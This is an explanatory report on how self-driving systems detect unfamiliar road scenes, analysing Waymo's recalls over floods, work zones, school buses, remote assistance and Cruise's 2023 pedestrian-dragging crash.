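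An adaptive version asked an expert for help when the variance passed a threshold. Filos and colleagues used validation data to set this threshold to achieve a chosen rate of missed dangers. The expert, again the autopilot, demonstrated what to do, and the system immediately updated its networks. Success on the hardest tasks rose with the number of demonstrations. But networks that learn this way can forget what they learned earlier, and the researchers left this problem unsolved.

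CARNOVEL is now mainly of historical interest. *Fail2Drive* (2026) continues its approach of testing planners on altered scenes in CARLA, with newer models. Much of the later work on detection uses large models with broad prior training instead of ensembles trained only on driving.

Ensembles fail when all their members make the same mistake. If none of the training recordings shows a fire hose across the road, every network might classify it as harmless debris, and the variance among their predictions would stay low. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) add in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that such measures generally apply only to covariate shift. If the right answer changes but the input looks the same, nothing causes the networks' predictions to diverge.

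### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from that list. Engineers train it on ordinary driving, so it should rebuild ordinary scenes well and strange ones badly. The score is the average squared difference between the image and its rebuilt copy, ‖x − x̂‖²/n, where x is the image, x̂ is the copy, and n is the number of pixel values. Engineers again set the threshold using ordinary recordings that they kept out of training.

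Using an autoencoder's reconstruction error to detect unfamiliar objects needs no labels, and it shows which part of the image caused the alarm. However, almost everything has edges and plain surfaces, so a flexible autoencoder can rebuild objects that its training data never contained. A white lorry lying on its side is mostly a plain surface, so it may produce a smaller error than a leafy hedge, which is familiar but full of fine detail.

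### Familiar objects and harmless surprises

Any of the detectors described so far can miss the unfamiliar situation created by a truck carrying traffic lights if it examines objects one at a time. The classifier labels each light with high confidence, the energy is low, the features are close to those of stored traffic lights, the ensemble members agree, and the autoencoder reconstructs the light well. These results are correct because each object is a traffic light, but it is dangerous for the vehicle to treat it as a signal for the road ahead.

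*Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues, 2025) defines a semantic anomaly by the relations between objects. A scene is anomalous if at least one pair of objects has a relation outside the set that is normal in traffic. Trucks and traffic lights are both common, for example, but a traffic light carried on a truck is outside that set. Nobody can list every normal relation, so in practice the detector needs some general knowledge of how streets work.

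A scene can also be highly unfamiliar but make no difference to driving, such as a giant inflatable gorilla on the roof of a car showroom. Sinha and colleagues (2022) give the example of a delivery drone. If it fails to detect a distant bird of an unknown breed, a collision is unlikely, but if it fails to detect a nearby tree, it may crash. They argue that engineers should therefore judge an unfamiliar input by its effect on the whole system. For a robotaxi, the relevant test is whether the unfamiliar thing could change which path is safe.

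They also distinguish distribution shift from "functional uncertainty", which concerns whether a particular model is reliable on a particular input. Even if the street matches the training distribution, a model can fail on a rare input because the recordings contained too few examples of it. How long an error lasts also matters. Missing an object in one image may be harmless if the next image corrects it, but a vehicle often spends a whole trip in the same weather, so an error caused by that weather is likely to recur.

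### Checks by language and vision-language models

Language models have some of the general knowledge that set C requires, but the larger ones can be slow. The 2024 system from Sinha and colleagues combines a fast check with a slow one. In the fast check, an object detector lists what is in view, and a small language model converts the list into features. The system compares these with stored features from normal operation. In the tests, the threshold was the 95th percentile of the scores from normal operation.

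An alarm triggers the slow check, in which a larger language model receives a description of the scene and a list of fallback manoeuvres. The model reasons in writing about the hazard, then chooses a fallback or lets the trip continue. Meanwhile, the planner makes only movements that keep the listed fallbacks possible. In a test with a real drone, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered the fast check, and the language model correctly allowed the landing.

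The small model took 0.028 seconds on an onboard computer, while written reasoning from GPT-4 over a network took 18.9 seconds on average. A car at 50 km/h would travel about 260 metres in that time. The safety guarantee holds only if the slow check finishes within a preset limit, and a vehicle can't count on that if its network connection is poor.

In the CARLA test, the fast check with Mistral, which is about 64 times larger than the small model, caught 95 per cent of anomalies with a 5 per cent false alarm rate. When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly, it caught 74 per cent with a 19 per cent false alarm rate. The comparison favours Mistral because it was given a perfect list of the objects in view, while GPT-4 relied on an object detector's output, as a real vehicle would.

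Brusnicki and colleagues used vision-language models to detect unfamiliar situations in images. Their method, SAVANT, has a model describe the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects, and the weather and light, then judge the image and descriptions together. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, SAVANT raised recall from 62 to 90 per cent, but it took five queries and about 18 seconds per image.

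They then used SAVANT to label almost 10,000 real images from CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes, and people checked about half of the labels. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on some of the checked images to answer in one step. On 1,020 other CODA images, it reached 93.8 per cent accuracy and 90.8 per cent recall, and took 0.08 seconds per image. Before this training, its accuracy was 55 per cent, barely better than guessing. This is the strongest result here on real images, although the model might do worse on images from another collection.

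Speeding up a model can also sharply reduce its recall. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) designed a check that runs once or twice a second alongside the driving software. They cut the time per check from about 25 seconds to half a second, partly by storing the model's parameters as four-bit numbers. With a different four-bit format, recall on video fell to 10.6 per cent, even though that format had been competitive on still images.

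In the same paper, Runwal and colleagues warn about near-perfect scores. An older kind of detector, which compares pixels with those of normal roads, had an AUROC of about 100 per cent at telling damaged roads from clean ones. But the images of damaged and clean roads came from separate datasets with different cameras, and they concluded that the detector had learned to separate the datasets.

A newer approach evaluates the vehicle's action instead of the scene. A stop sign on a billboard and a charged fire hose on the road are both unusual, but the vehicle shouldn't brake for the first or drive over the second. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, gave a vision-language model part of a video clip from before the vehicle's decisive move. The model named the action the scene required (continue, slow, stop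 or wait), then compared it with what the vehicle did.

On 235 computer-generated clips, this method was 83.0 per cent accurate, against 74.5 per cent when the same model judged each video in one step. It missed 25 of the 110 wrong actions instead of 51, but raised 15 false alarms instead of 9. A variant with hand-marked decision times caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, which are usually more dangerous. That variant took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip, which might be fast enough for reviewing recordings but is far too slow for live driving.

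| Detector | Source | Test | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Sinha and colleagues | Simulated scenes | 40% | 13% |
| CLIP features, known routes | Sinha and colleagues | Simulated scenes | 86% | 5% |
| CLIP features, new routes | Sinha and colleagues | Simulated scenes | 99% | 57% |
| Mistral features, perfect object list | Sinha and colleagues | Simulated scenes | 95% | 5% |
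| Specially trained vision-language model | Brusnicki and colleagues | Real images | 91% | 3% |
| Comparison of required and actual action | Adejumo and colleagues | Generated clips | 77% | 12% |

The tests differ too much for a ranking, and none of them used the detector of a commercial robotaxi.

### The price of a cautious threshold

A false-alarm rate that looks small in a paper can be unworkable across a fleet. Suppose a fleet drives 550,000 miles a day, about Waymo's current pace, and encounters 200 dangerous unfamiliar scenes. The detector raises an alarm when its unfamiliarity score exceeds a threshold. Apart from the mileage, the inputs in this table are invented, and the remaining figures are calculated from the inputs.

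| Threshold | False alarms per 1,000 miles | Needless stops or requests a day | Dangerous scenes missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 11,000 | 10 |
| Medium | 2 | 1,100 | 40 |
| High | 0.2 | 110 | 100 |

At the medium threshold, the fleet would raise 1,100 needless alarms a day (0.002 per mile × 550,000 miles). Moving from medium to low would catch 30 more dangerous scenes but add 9,900 needless alarms, or 330 for each extra scene. That may be worthwhile if an alarm only makes the vehicle slow down for a second, but it isn't if each alarm stops a vehicle in a live lane or occupies a remote worker. The low threshold would add about four needless alarms for every remote assistance stop that Waymo's vehicles already make in California.

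Published detectors raise far too many false alarms to meet even the medium threshold of two per 1,000 miles. A vehicle averaging 20 mph takes 180 seconds to drive a mile, so a detector that runs once a second makes 180 checks per mile. At the 3 per cent false-alarm rate of Brusnicki and colleagues' model, it would raise five or six false alarms every mile. Meeting the threshold would require a rate of one in 90,000 checks, about 2,700 times lower.

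The real gap is probably smaller. Consecutive images are similar, so many false alarms would belong to the same episode, and the normal images in CODA may be harder than those from everyday driving. Engineers can also require several alarms in a row before the vehicle reacts. But if the vehicle checks once a second and waits for five alarms, it would travel about 45 metres at 20 mph before reacting, which could be too late if the hazard is a hose across the lane.

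## Driving on through floods, work zones, school bus stops and police directions

In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's vehicles drove into floodwater, along closed freeway lanes and past stopped school buses. In some cases the software had detected the hazard but responded wrongly, and in others it apparently had not detected it.

Much of the public evidence comes from software recalls, which are safety recalls filed with NHTSA whose remedy is a software update. The vehicles usually keep running, and the update often comes before the recall. US law requires manufacturers to report a safety defect even if they have already fixed it, as NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains. NHTSA publishes the recall reports, but Waymo writes them, so they give the company's version of events. Waymo left the cause field empty in its reports on school buses, floods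 and work zones, so outsiders have to work out the causes from its defect descriptions and lists of dates.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the vehicle detected water that might be impassable, slowed and kept going. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the vehicle away but nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May. It described the defect as limited to "higher speed roadways", where a vehicle might slow for a flooded lane without stopping.

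Perception therefore worked at least in part. The software may have had no instruction to stop for water of uncertain depth, an instruction that favoured driving on, or a learned preference for driving on that no engineer wrote. Waymo's report does not establish which of these was the fault, or what probability the software assigned to the water being deep.

The limit to faster roads suggests one possible explanation, which is that stopping is more dangerous there because another car may hit the stopped vehicle from behind. Suppose, using invented figures, that driving into deep water is 50 times as bad as a needless stop on a slow street. Stopping is then the better choice whenever the chance of deep water is above about 2 per cent (1 in 51). If a needless stop is ten times as bad on a fast road, that threshold rises to about 17 per cent (10 in 60). Software that estimated the chance at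 10 per cent would therefore stop on the slow street but drive on along the fast road. If the estimate was too low because the training data contained few floods, the original problem would still be distribution shift.

On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted where and when its vehicles could drive, using weather-related controls and map changes to exclude conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. These limits shrink the operational design domain, but they don't change how a vehicle responds to a flood that nobody predicted. In its reply to the recall, NHTSA said the final remedy was still under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

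Despite the restrictions, the vehicles were soon entering flooded streets again. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May for this reason, and SFist (2026) puts the suspension about two weeks after the recall. The weather controls may have missed these floods, or the floods may have been on slower streets that the restrictions did not cover. In November, Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) still listed flooding among the conditions that automated vehicles had handled badly in California, although it described no particular case.

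### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo vehicles entered freeway construction zones 13 times in 38 days. In Phoenix, one drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five more did so on 19 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its vehicles learned of closures and responded to them. Then, on 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction.

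Elliot Slade, a passenger in one such vehicle in May, told The New York Times, in the report that The Star reprinted, that it swerved through the cones, accelerated to highway speed in the closed lane and wove past a truck and workers. Highway patrol officers sounded their sirens and shouted at it to stop. Slade pressed the support button, but nobody answered until the vehicle had left the freeway on its own.

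Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June, saying that the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. In the first case, a vehicle might detect the cones but cross them to avoid something else, such as a car braking ahead. Waymo did not identify the other hazards. Failing to recognise the zone is closer to distribution shift. For Phoenix, Waymo reported only that the vehicles did not recognise the closure signs. For the Bay Area it gave both explanations, so it is not publicly known how many of the seven vehicles had each fault.

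Work zones are common, but their layout changes from night to night. In the simulator tests by Gerstenecker and colleagues, one network failed at roadworks when the cones were missing, and another failed when the main warning sign was missing. Waymo's software may have relied on similarly few cues. Testing this would require the sensor recordings, or at least a description of where the signs and cones stood.

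The June update addressed both explanations. It improved recognition of construction zones and ranked them above other freeway hazards. It also made vehicles slow down if they detected that they might already be inside a zone, which limits the danger when recognition fails at the entrance. Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned closures and give more remote assistance to vehicles that had entered one.

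All driverless vehicles had the update by 29 June. Waymo said it began returning to freeways on 25 June, while The Star reports that freeway routes in four metropolitan areas resumed in late July. The earlier date may refer to trips without passengers.

### California's freeway ban

The entries resumed in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car site's account of a later Waymo recall report, lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The first eight include the one on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November.

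The California DMV banned Waymo's vehicles from freeways on 11 November. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman called the vehicles an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they repeatedly entered zones where people were working (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). According to CBS News, the DMV also said that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over the May incidents. The DMV therefore imposed the ban partly because it judged that Waymo's fixes had failed.

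The ban covers both passenger service and driverless testing. It has no end date, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Before the ban can be lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its vehicles can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The company can still test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Waymo says the Route 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions. It called them "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).

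On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall over closed lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles by AutoSpies' count. Waymo told Reuters that in unusual circumstances a vehicle could enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo had not finished the remedy by 20 November, so the only protection was to keep the fleet off freeways.

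If AutoSpies' figures are right, Waymo had 11 closed-lane incidents in 40 days in the autumn, compared with 13 entries in 38 days in the spring. The second recall covered 16 per cent more vehicles than the first. The June update did not end the problem, though it may have lowered the rate per freeway mile. Checking this would require the freeway mileage for both periods.

### Officers directing traffic

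The DMV also cited an incident on Interstate 280 in San Francisco on 6 November, when officers were running a traffic break, or rolling road block, so that debris could be cleared from the road. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes during a traffic break to hold traffic back. A Waymo sped past stopped vehicles and tried to get around the patrol cars. Freedom Bunker reports that several officers had to block its path with their cars before it stayed back, and that the highway patrol had no communication with the company about the incident.

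A traffic break is plausibly an unfamiliar input. Patrol cars, flashing lights and slow traffic are each familiar, but the patrol cars signal drivers to stay behind by how they move together. Alternatively, the software may have recognised the patrol cars but lacked a rule against passing them. The public accounts describe only what the vehicle did, so it is unclear which explanation is correct.

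The June update had improved how the robotaxi responded to emergency vehicles, but only if the robotaxi detected that it might be in a construction zone. A traffic break on an open freeway could easily not meet that condition.

Waymo's other recall of 19 November addressed a different fault, at junctions where officers direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies traces the recall to a crash on 8 May 2026. A Waymo stopped at an officer's signal, but crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer from its sensors. The junction looked clear, so the Waymo moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo similarly told Reuters that its vehicle followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view.

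The vehicle had recognised the officer and obeyed the signal, so it did not simply fail to understand an unfamiliar scene. The software most likely lacked a rule that an order to stop remains in force while the officer is out of sight. A planner that considers only the latest view of the junction cannot apply such a rule, because the same view can call for waiting or driving depending on what the officer did a few seconds earlier. The software has to remember the signal, and it also needs a way to decide when the order has ended, or the vehicle could keep waiting after the officer has left.

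Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, the day of the traffic break on I-280. The recall covers manually controlled intersections, so even a perfect update might not have helped on the freeway. By 20 November, the whole fleet had had the update for only two weeks, which is too short to judge whether it works.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

The school bus failures began with a software change. On 22 September 2025, a school bus in Atlanta stopped to let students off, with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. A Waymo approached from a side street on the bus's right. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the Waymo stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to the students, and drove away past its left side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's vehicles were driving about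 two million miles a week, and the agency considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software included features meant to keep its vehicles from blocking public buses, school buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a Waymo waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path.

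This could happen even on a familiar street. The rule about obstructing buses was reasonable, but the software ranked it above the duty to remain stopped, and the new predictions triggered it at the wrong time. "Wrong rule" is the closest label, although the rule had caused no such trouble before the predictions changed. Engineers who tested only how accurately the new method predicted movements could have missed its effect on a stopped vehicle.

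Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. The company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. After the update, the software no longer ranked clearing the way above waiting for the bus. Waymo linked 12 police citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

The August release may not explain every case. Atlanta's school district counted six violations since May 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). If the earliest happened before the release, it must have had another cause. Waymo's explanation covers only vehicles that stopped or were stopping and then moved too soon. A vehicle that never detected the bus would need a different fix.

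In Austin, Texas, the school district documented 19 violations by Waymo vehicles after the school year began. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the Waymo and was still in the road. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that the district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to.

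Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told KSAT that the November updates had made its vehicles better than human drivers at handling school buses. But the district recorded at least five violations after Waymo had announced a fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

### A wrong answer from remote assistance

One violation after the update happened differently. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The street has two through lanes in each direction, a left-turn lane for eastbound traffic and no central divider. The speed limit is 35 mph, and the morning was clear and dry.

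The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo travelling east in the left through lane was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the adjacent westbound lane. The Waymo sent remote assistance a confirmation request that read "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another passenger vehicle passed the bus in the right eastbound lane.

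A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, as did the passenger vehicle behind it. In all, six vehicles passed the stopped bus, and none crashed.

The human agent's wrong answer led directly to the violation. The reason for the error is still unknown. The NTSB's account leaves out what the agent could see, how long the agent had to answer and whether the flashing lights were visible in the images. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

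The Waymo had correctly and lawfully stopped, but the system's design let one mistaken answer set it moving. Waymo could have required a second person to agree before a vehicle passed a possible school bus, though vehicles would then have waited longer behind buses that had switched off their signals. Less than six weeks earlier, NHTSA had asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how remote assistance was involved at stopped school buses and what criteria governed the decision to proceed.

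The November update changed how the software ranked two goals, so it could not have corrected the human agent's answer. This vehicle moved because the agent told it that the bus's signals were inactive. Two days later, the Austin district reported another incident, involving a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB is investigating both, along with earlier cases in the city.

### School bus violations after the update

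NHTSA opened a recall query on 6 November 2026 to determine whether the school bus remedy was adequate. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* gives its number as RQ26006 and the remedy date as 17 November 2025. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA said most of the incidents happened after the remedy date.

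Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026". This is compatible with NHTSA's finding, because most of the later incidents could have happened between November 2025 and March 2026, before further changes took effect.

Neither statement measures how often the vehicles now fail. NHTSA was comparing about two months in which the fault was widespread with almost a year after the update, and the fleet was growing. School districts probably also watched more closely once the problem was public. However, a lack of citations does not prove that there were no violations. Waymo's recall report describes a vehicle that passed a school bus on 22 September 2025 without being cited. Schools were also closed for much of the summer. A better measure would be violations per thousand encounters with a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo in December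 2025 how often each vehicle had encountered one, so the agency may be able to calculate this rate.

### Whether a fix covers similar cases

Waymo's fixes ranged from new limits on where vehicles could drive to software changes. In four cases, a similar failure followed within five months.

| Fix | Date in place | Next dated failure | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus update | 17 November 2025 | 12 January 2026 | 56 days |
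| Limits on driving in flood conditions | 20 April 2026 | May 2026 | About a month or less |
| Measures for freeway closures | After 20 April 2026 | 18 May 2026 | Less than 28 days |
| Work-zone update | 29 June 2026 | October or early November 2026 | At least 94 days |

These intervals don't show that the longer-lasting fixes were better, because the vehicles' exposure to the relevant conditions differed. The work-zone update, for instance, had little chance to fail until the fleet returned to freeways in large numbers.

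Some of the later failures had a different cause from the one Waymo had repaired. The school bus update removed a bad ranking of goals, but vehicles still depended on answers from remote staff. The first closure measures in Phoenix dealt with planned work zones and ramp signs, whereas the Bay Area vehicles drove between cones.

The autumn work-zone entries are harder to explain this way. The June recall concerned vehicles that entered construction zones and drove at speed, and the November recall concerned vehicles that entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving. The update may have missed unusual layouts, or it may have failed on the same kind of layout as before. Outsiders can't tell which unless Waymo publishes the scenes or a detailed comparison of them.

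Handling the reported cases correctly is weak evidence that a fix will work in other scenes. Even if the updated software handled all 13 spring scenes correctly, and those scenes were a random sample of the work zones it would encounter, its true failure rate could still be as high as 21 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/13)). The evidence would be weaker than this calculation implies, because engineers used those scenes to design the fix. Waymo presumably tested the update on many more scenes, but the recall report contains no test results.

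An older recall offers some evidence that a fix can last. In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles because its software sometimes failed to detect chains, gates and similar barriers. KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* reports 16 collisions between 2022 and 2024, none causing injuries. Waymo had finished updating the vehicles in December 2024, and its later recalls concern other faults. But chains and gates are a narrower problem than work zones, since the correct response is nearly always to avoid hitting them. Even so, Waymo had already needed a separate recall after a vehicle hit a utility pole in May 2024.

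Recalls are a biased measure of Waymo's progress because nobody files a report when a vehicle handles a closed lane correctly. A Waymo spokesperson described the November recalls as "standard steps" in refining the technology, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. That is a fair description of the process, and each update may have prevented many failures.

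But Waymo has set itself a higher standard. Franklin Trujillo, who leads its expansion into new cities, told The New York Times, in the report reprinted by The Star, that the goal is to handle edge cases "regardless if we've seen them before". The company has not yet shown that its software can reliably handle work zones, which it has seen many times.

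## Stopping and asking for remote help when unsure

When a robotaxi's software detects a problem, the vehicle may slow down, pull over, stop in its lane or ask remote staff for confirmation. Engineers call this fallback. It can limit harm in scenes that training did not cover, but only if the vehicle chooses a suitable response and a suitable place to stop.

Much of the public information comes from letters to Edward Markey, a US senator who questioned seven companies about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied in February, as did Waymo. Tesla, Zoox, Motional, Nuro and May Mobility followed in March. The letters describe how the companies designed their systems to work, but give very little data on how often they work that way.

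### Choosing how to stop

Many events can trigger a fallback, including the loss of a sensor or data connection, a detected collision, a snow-covered road, and a scene that the vehicle's software cannot interpret with confidence.

Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, graded each equipment fault by how well the vehicle could still drive. Its public scheme was unusually detailed. It appears in an analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator together with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

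| State | Fault | Vehicle's response |
|---|---|---|
| DS1 | Minor fault, full driving ability | Finishes its shift |
| DS2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, then returns for repair |
| DS3 | Fault that puts safe driving at risk | Pulls over at the roadside and waits for staff |
| DS4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually on a backup system and steers clear of places such as junctions |
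| DS5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

An unfamiliar scene is harder to assess than a malfunction because nothing is broken and driving on may be safe. Motional's vehicles typically stop or slow to a crawl before they request help. Waymo's vehicles may request help even when the software could confidently proceed, and they keep making driving decisions while they wait.

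According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), its vehicles choose where to pull over by combining live conditions, such as an open stretch of kerb, with detailed map information about the road. They weigh safety, parking law, the passenger's experience and the effect on traffic. Waymo uses the same approach for ordinary drop-offs and for reaching a minimal risk condition. Waymo does not say how the weights change in an emergency, when parking law and passenger comfort should presumably count for less.

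### The request and the answer

At Waymo, a central system assigns each request to an available remote assistance agent certified for that type of question. The agent looks at the vehicle's camera feeds. Zoox's staff can also see which moves the vehicle intends to make. Motional's vehicles send a proposed plan with the request, and its agents can see outside the vehicle but not into the cabin.

A remote agent's answer can be as simple as confirming that the cabin is clean, or it can involve drawing a path around an obstacle. In Motional's example of a blocked pick-up area, the vehicle might propose waiting and the agent might suggest two lane changes to get past.

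Waymo says its remote agents answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, but gives no upper limit. It also says its vehicles resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent answers. If so, most requests have no effect on the trip, and the number of requests would exaggerate how much the vehicles depend on people.

Transmission accounts for little of the delay. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way time of about 150 milliseconds to the company's American centres and 250 milliseconds to its centres in the Philippines. A car at 30 mph travels a little over three metres in 250 milliseconds, but 67 metres in the five seconds that an agent might spend studying the scene. Even if the car is stationary, a cyclist may have arrived by then, so the car has to check the agent's answer against its current sensor readings before it moves.

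If remote help fails, the operator sends someone to the vehicle. Waymo's Event Response Team, senior agents based in the United States, handles crashes, talks to the police and arranges towing. Roadside staff or outside tow companies can retrieve the vehicle. In the meantime, remote staff can play recorded messages through the vehicle's external speakers, for example to ask a driver behind to back up.

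Handling a request can also help reduce later ones. Motional uses plans reviewed by its agents as training data, which gives it examples of the scenes its software had trouble handling. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by March 2026. These are shares of the total, so they do not show whether the number of interactions fell.

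### Remote assistance and remote driving

In remote driving, a person steers, accelerates and brakes over a network, whereas remote assistance leaves the automated driving system in control. The companies distinguish between the two differently in their letters.

| Company | Ordinary help | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answers questions and suggests paths | None, but a special tool can prompt a stopped vehicle to creep forward at 2 mph |
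| Zoox | Assesses scenes and suggests paths | None |
| Motional | Approves the vehicle's plan or suggests another | None |
| Tesla | Gives advice, changes the path, nudges the vehicle forwards or backwards, reboots systems | Last resort, at up to 10 mph |

Tesla's staff can take direct control only after everything else has failed. The vehicle must be stationary, and its software checks the quality of the connection before it accepts any command. Tesla says direct control lets it move a badly placed vehicle without waiting for a firefighter or its field staff.

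Waymo's tool lets a member of its Event Response Team prompt a vehicle that has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road to roll a short distance, at a fixed steering angle, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. Waymo does not count it as remote driving. It differs from Tesla's arrangement, but less than the companies' terms imply, because in both cases a remote person decides that a stuck vehicle should move and roughly where.

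Baidu was not among the seven companies, so there is no equivalent letter for Apollo Go. Waymo contrasts itself with US and Chinese companies that use remote driving but does not name Baidu in its letter.

### How many people answer the requests

After a hearing in San Francisco in March 2026, KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that Waymo "employs 70 remote operators" for about 3,000 vehicles. Waymo's letter to Markey, however, gives about 70 as the number of agents on duty worldwide at any given time, not the total employed, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the figure the same way.

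The number employed must be several times larger than 70, because keeping 70 posts filled around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week. That is nearly 300 people at 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Waymo has not published the total.

There was one agent for every 43 vehicles in the fleet. The agent count includes the Event Response Team, so fewer than 70 people were available for routine questions, though some of the vehicles would also have been parked or charging. The fleet has since grown to roughly 4,000, so the ratio may have changed.

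On an ordinary day, the workload looks manageable. Waymo's vehicles were driving about four million miles a week in February. At California's later rate of 4.9 remote assistance stops per 1,000 miles, that would mean about 117 stops an hour, or fewer than two per agent, plus requests from vehicles that did not stop. But a low average does not help when many vehicles send requests at once, as they did in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

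All seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often their remote staff help vehicles, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo called the figure a trade secret. California's data on remote assistance stops now provide some of this information.

Markey's office also objected that about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need only a Philippine driving licence. Waymo replied that it trains them on American road rules and keeps the most complex tasks in the United States. The concern is reasonable, since an agent may have to interpret a local sign or signal. However, the agent who gave the wrong answer about a school bus in Austin was in Michigan, so location probably does not explain that error.

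### How a pullover injured a pedestrian

Whether a stop is safe depends on what is around and underneath the vehicle. The clearest example is Cruise's crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, which Exponent reconstructed from the vehicle's recordings.

Shortly before 9:30 p.m., a Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light on Market Street. When the light turned green, both moved off. A pedestrian entered the crossing on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her while the robotaxi was travelling at 17.6 mph in the next lane, and the impact threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi's software had detected her long before the collision and classified her correctly.

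The robotaxi hit her too. According to Fortune (2024), it stopped but then began to pull over with her pinned beneath it. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) and severely injured her.

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision by estimating how serious the collision was. It took into account whether the vehicle had hit a large object, such as a car, or something it should treat as a person, and whether the impact was at the front, rear or side. Cruise says the software wrongly classified this collision as a side impact, so the vehicle pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. An error in its map data contributed, because the software did not recognise that the vehicle was already in the outermost lane. Exponent also found that the software had failed to detect where the woman was, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged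 pedestrian 20 feet*.

Cruise had a good reason for having its vehicles pull over after a minor scrape, because a vehicle that stays in a traffic lane may cause a second crash. But pulling over after hitting a person is safe only if the software has correctly located that person. A rule that kept the vehicle still whenever it had hit a pedestrian and lost track of them would probably have prevented the dragging, even with the wrong impact location and the wrong map.

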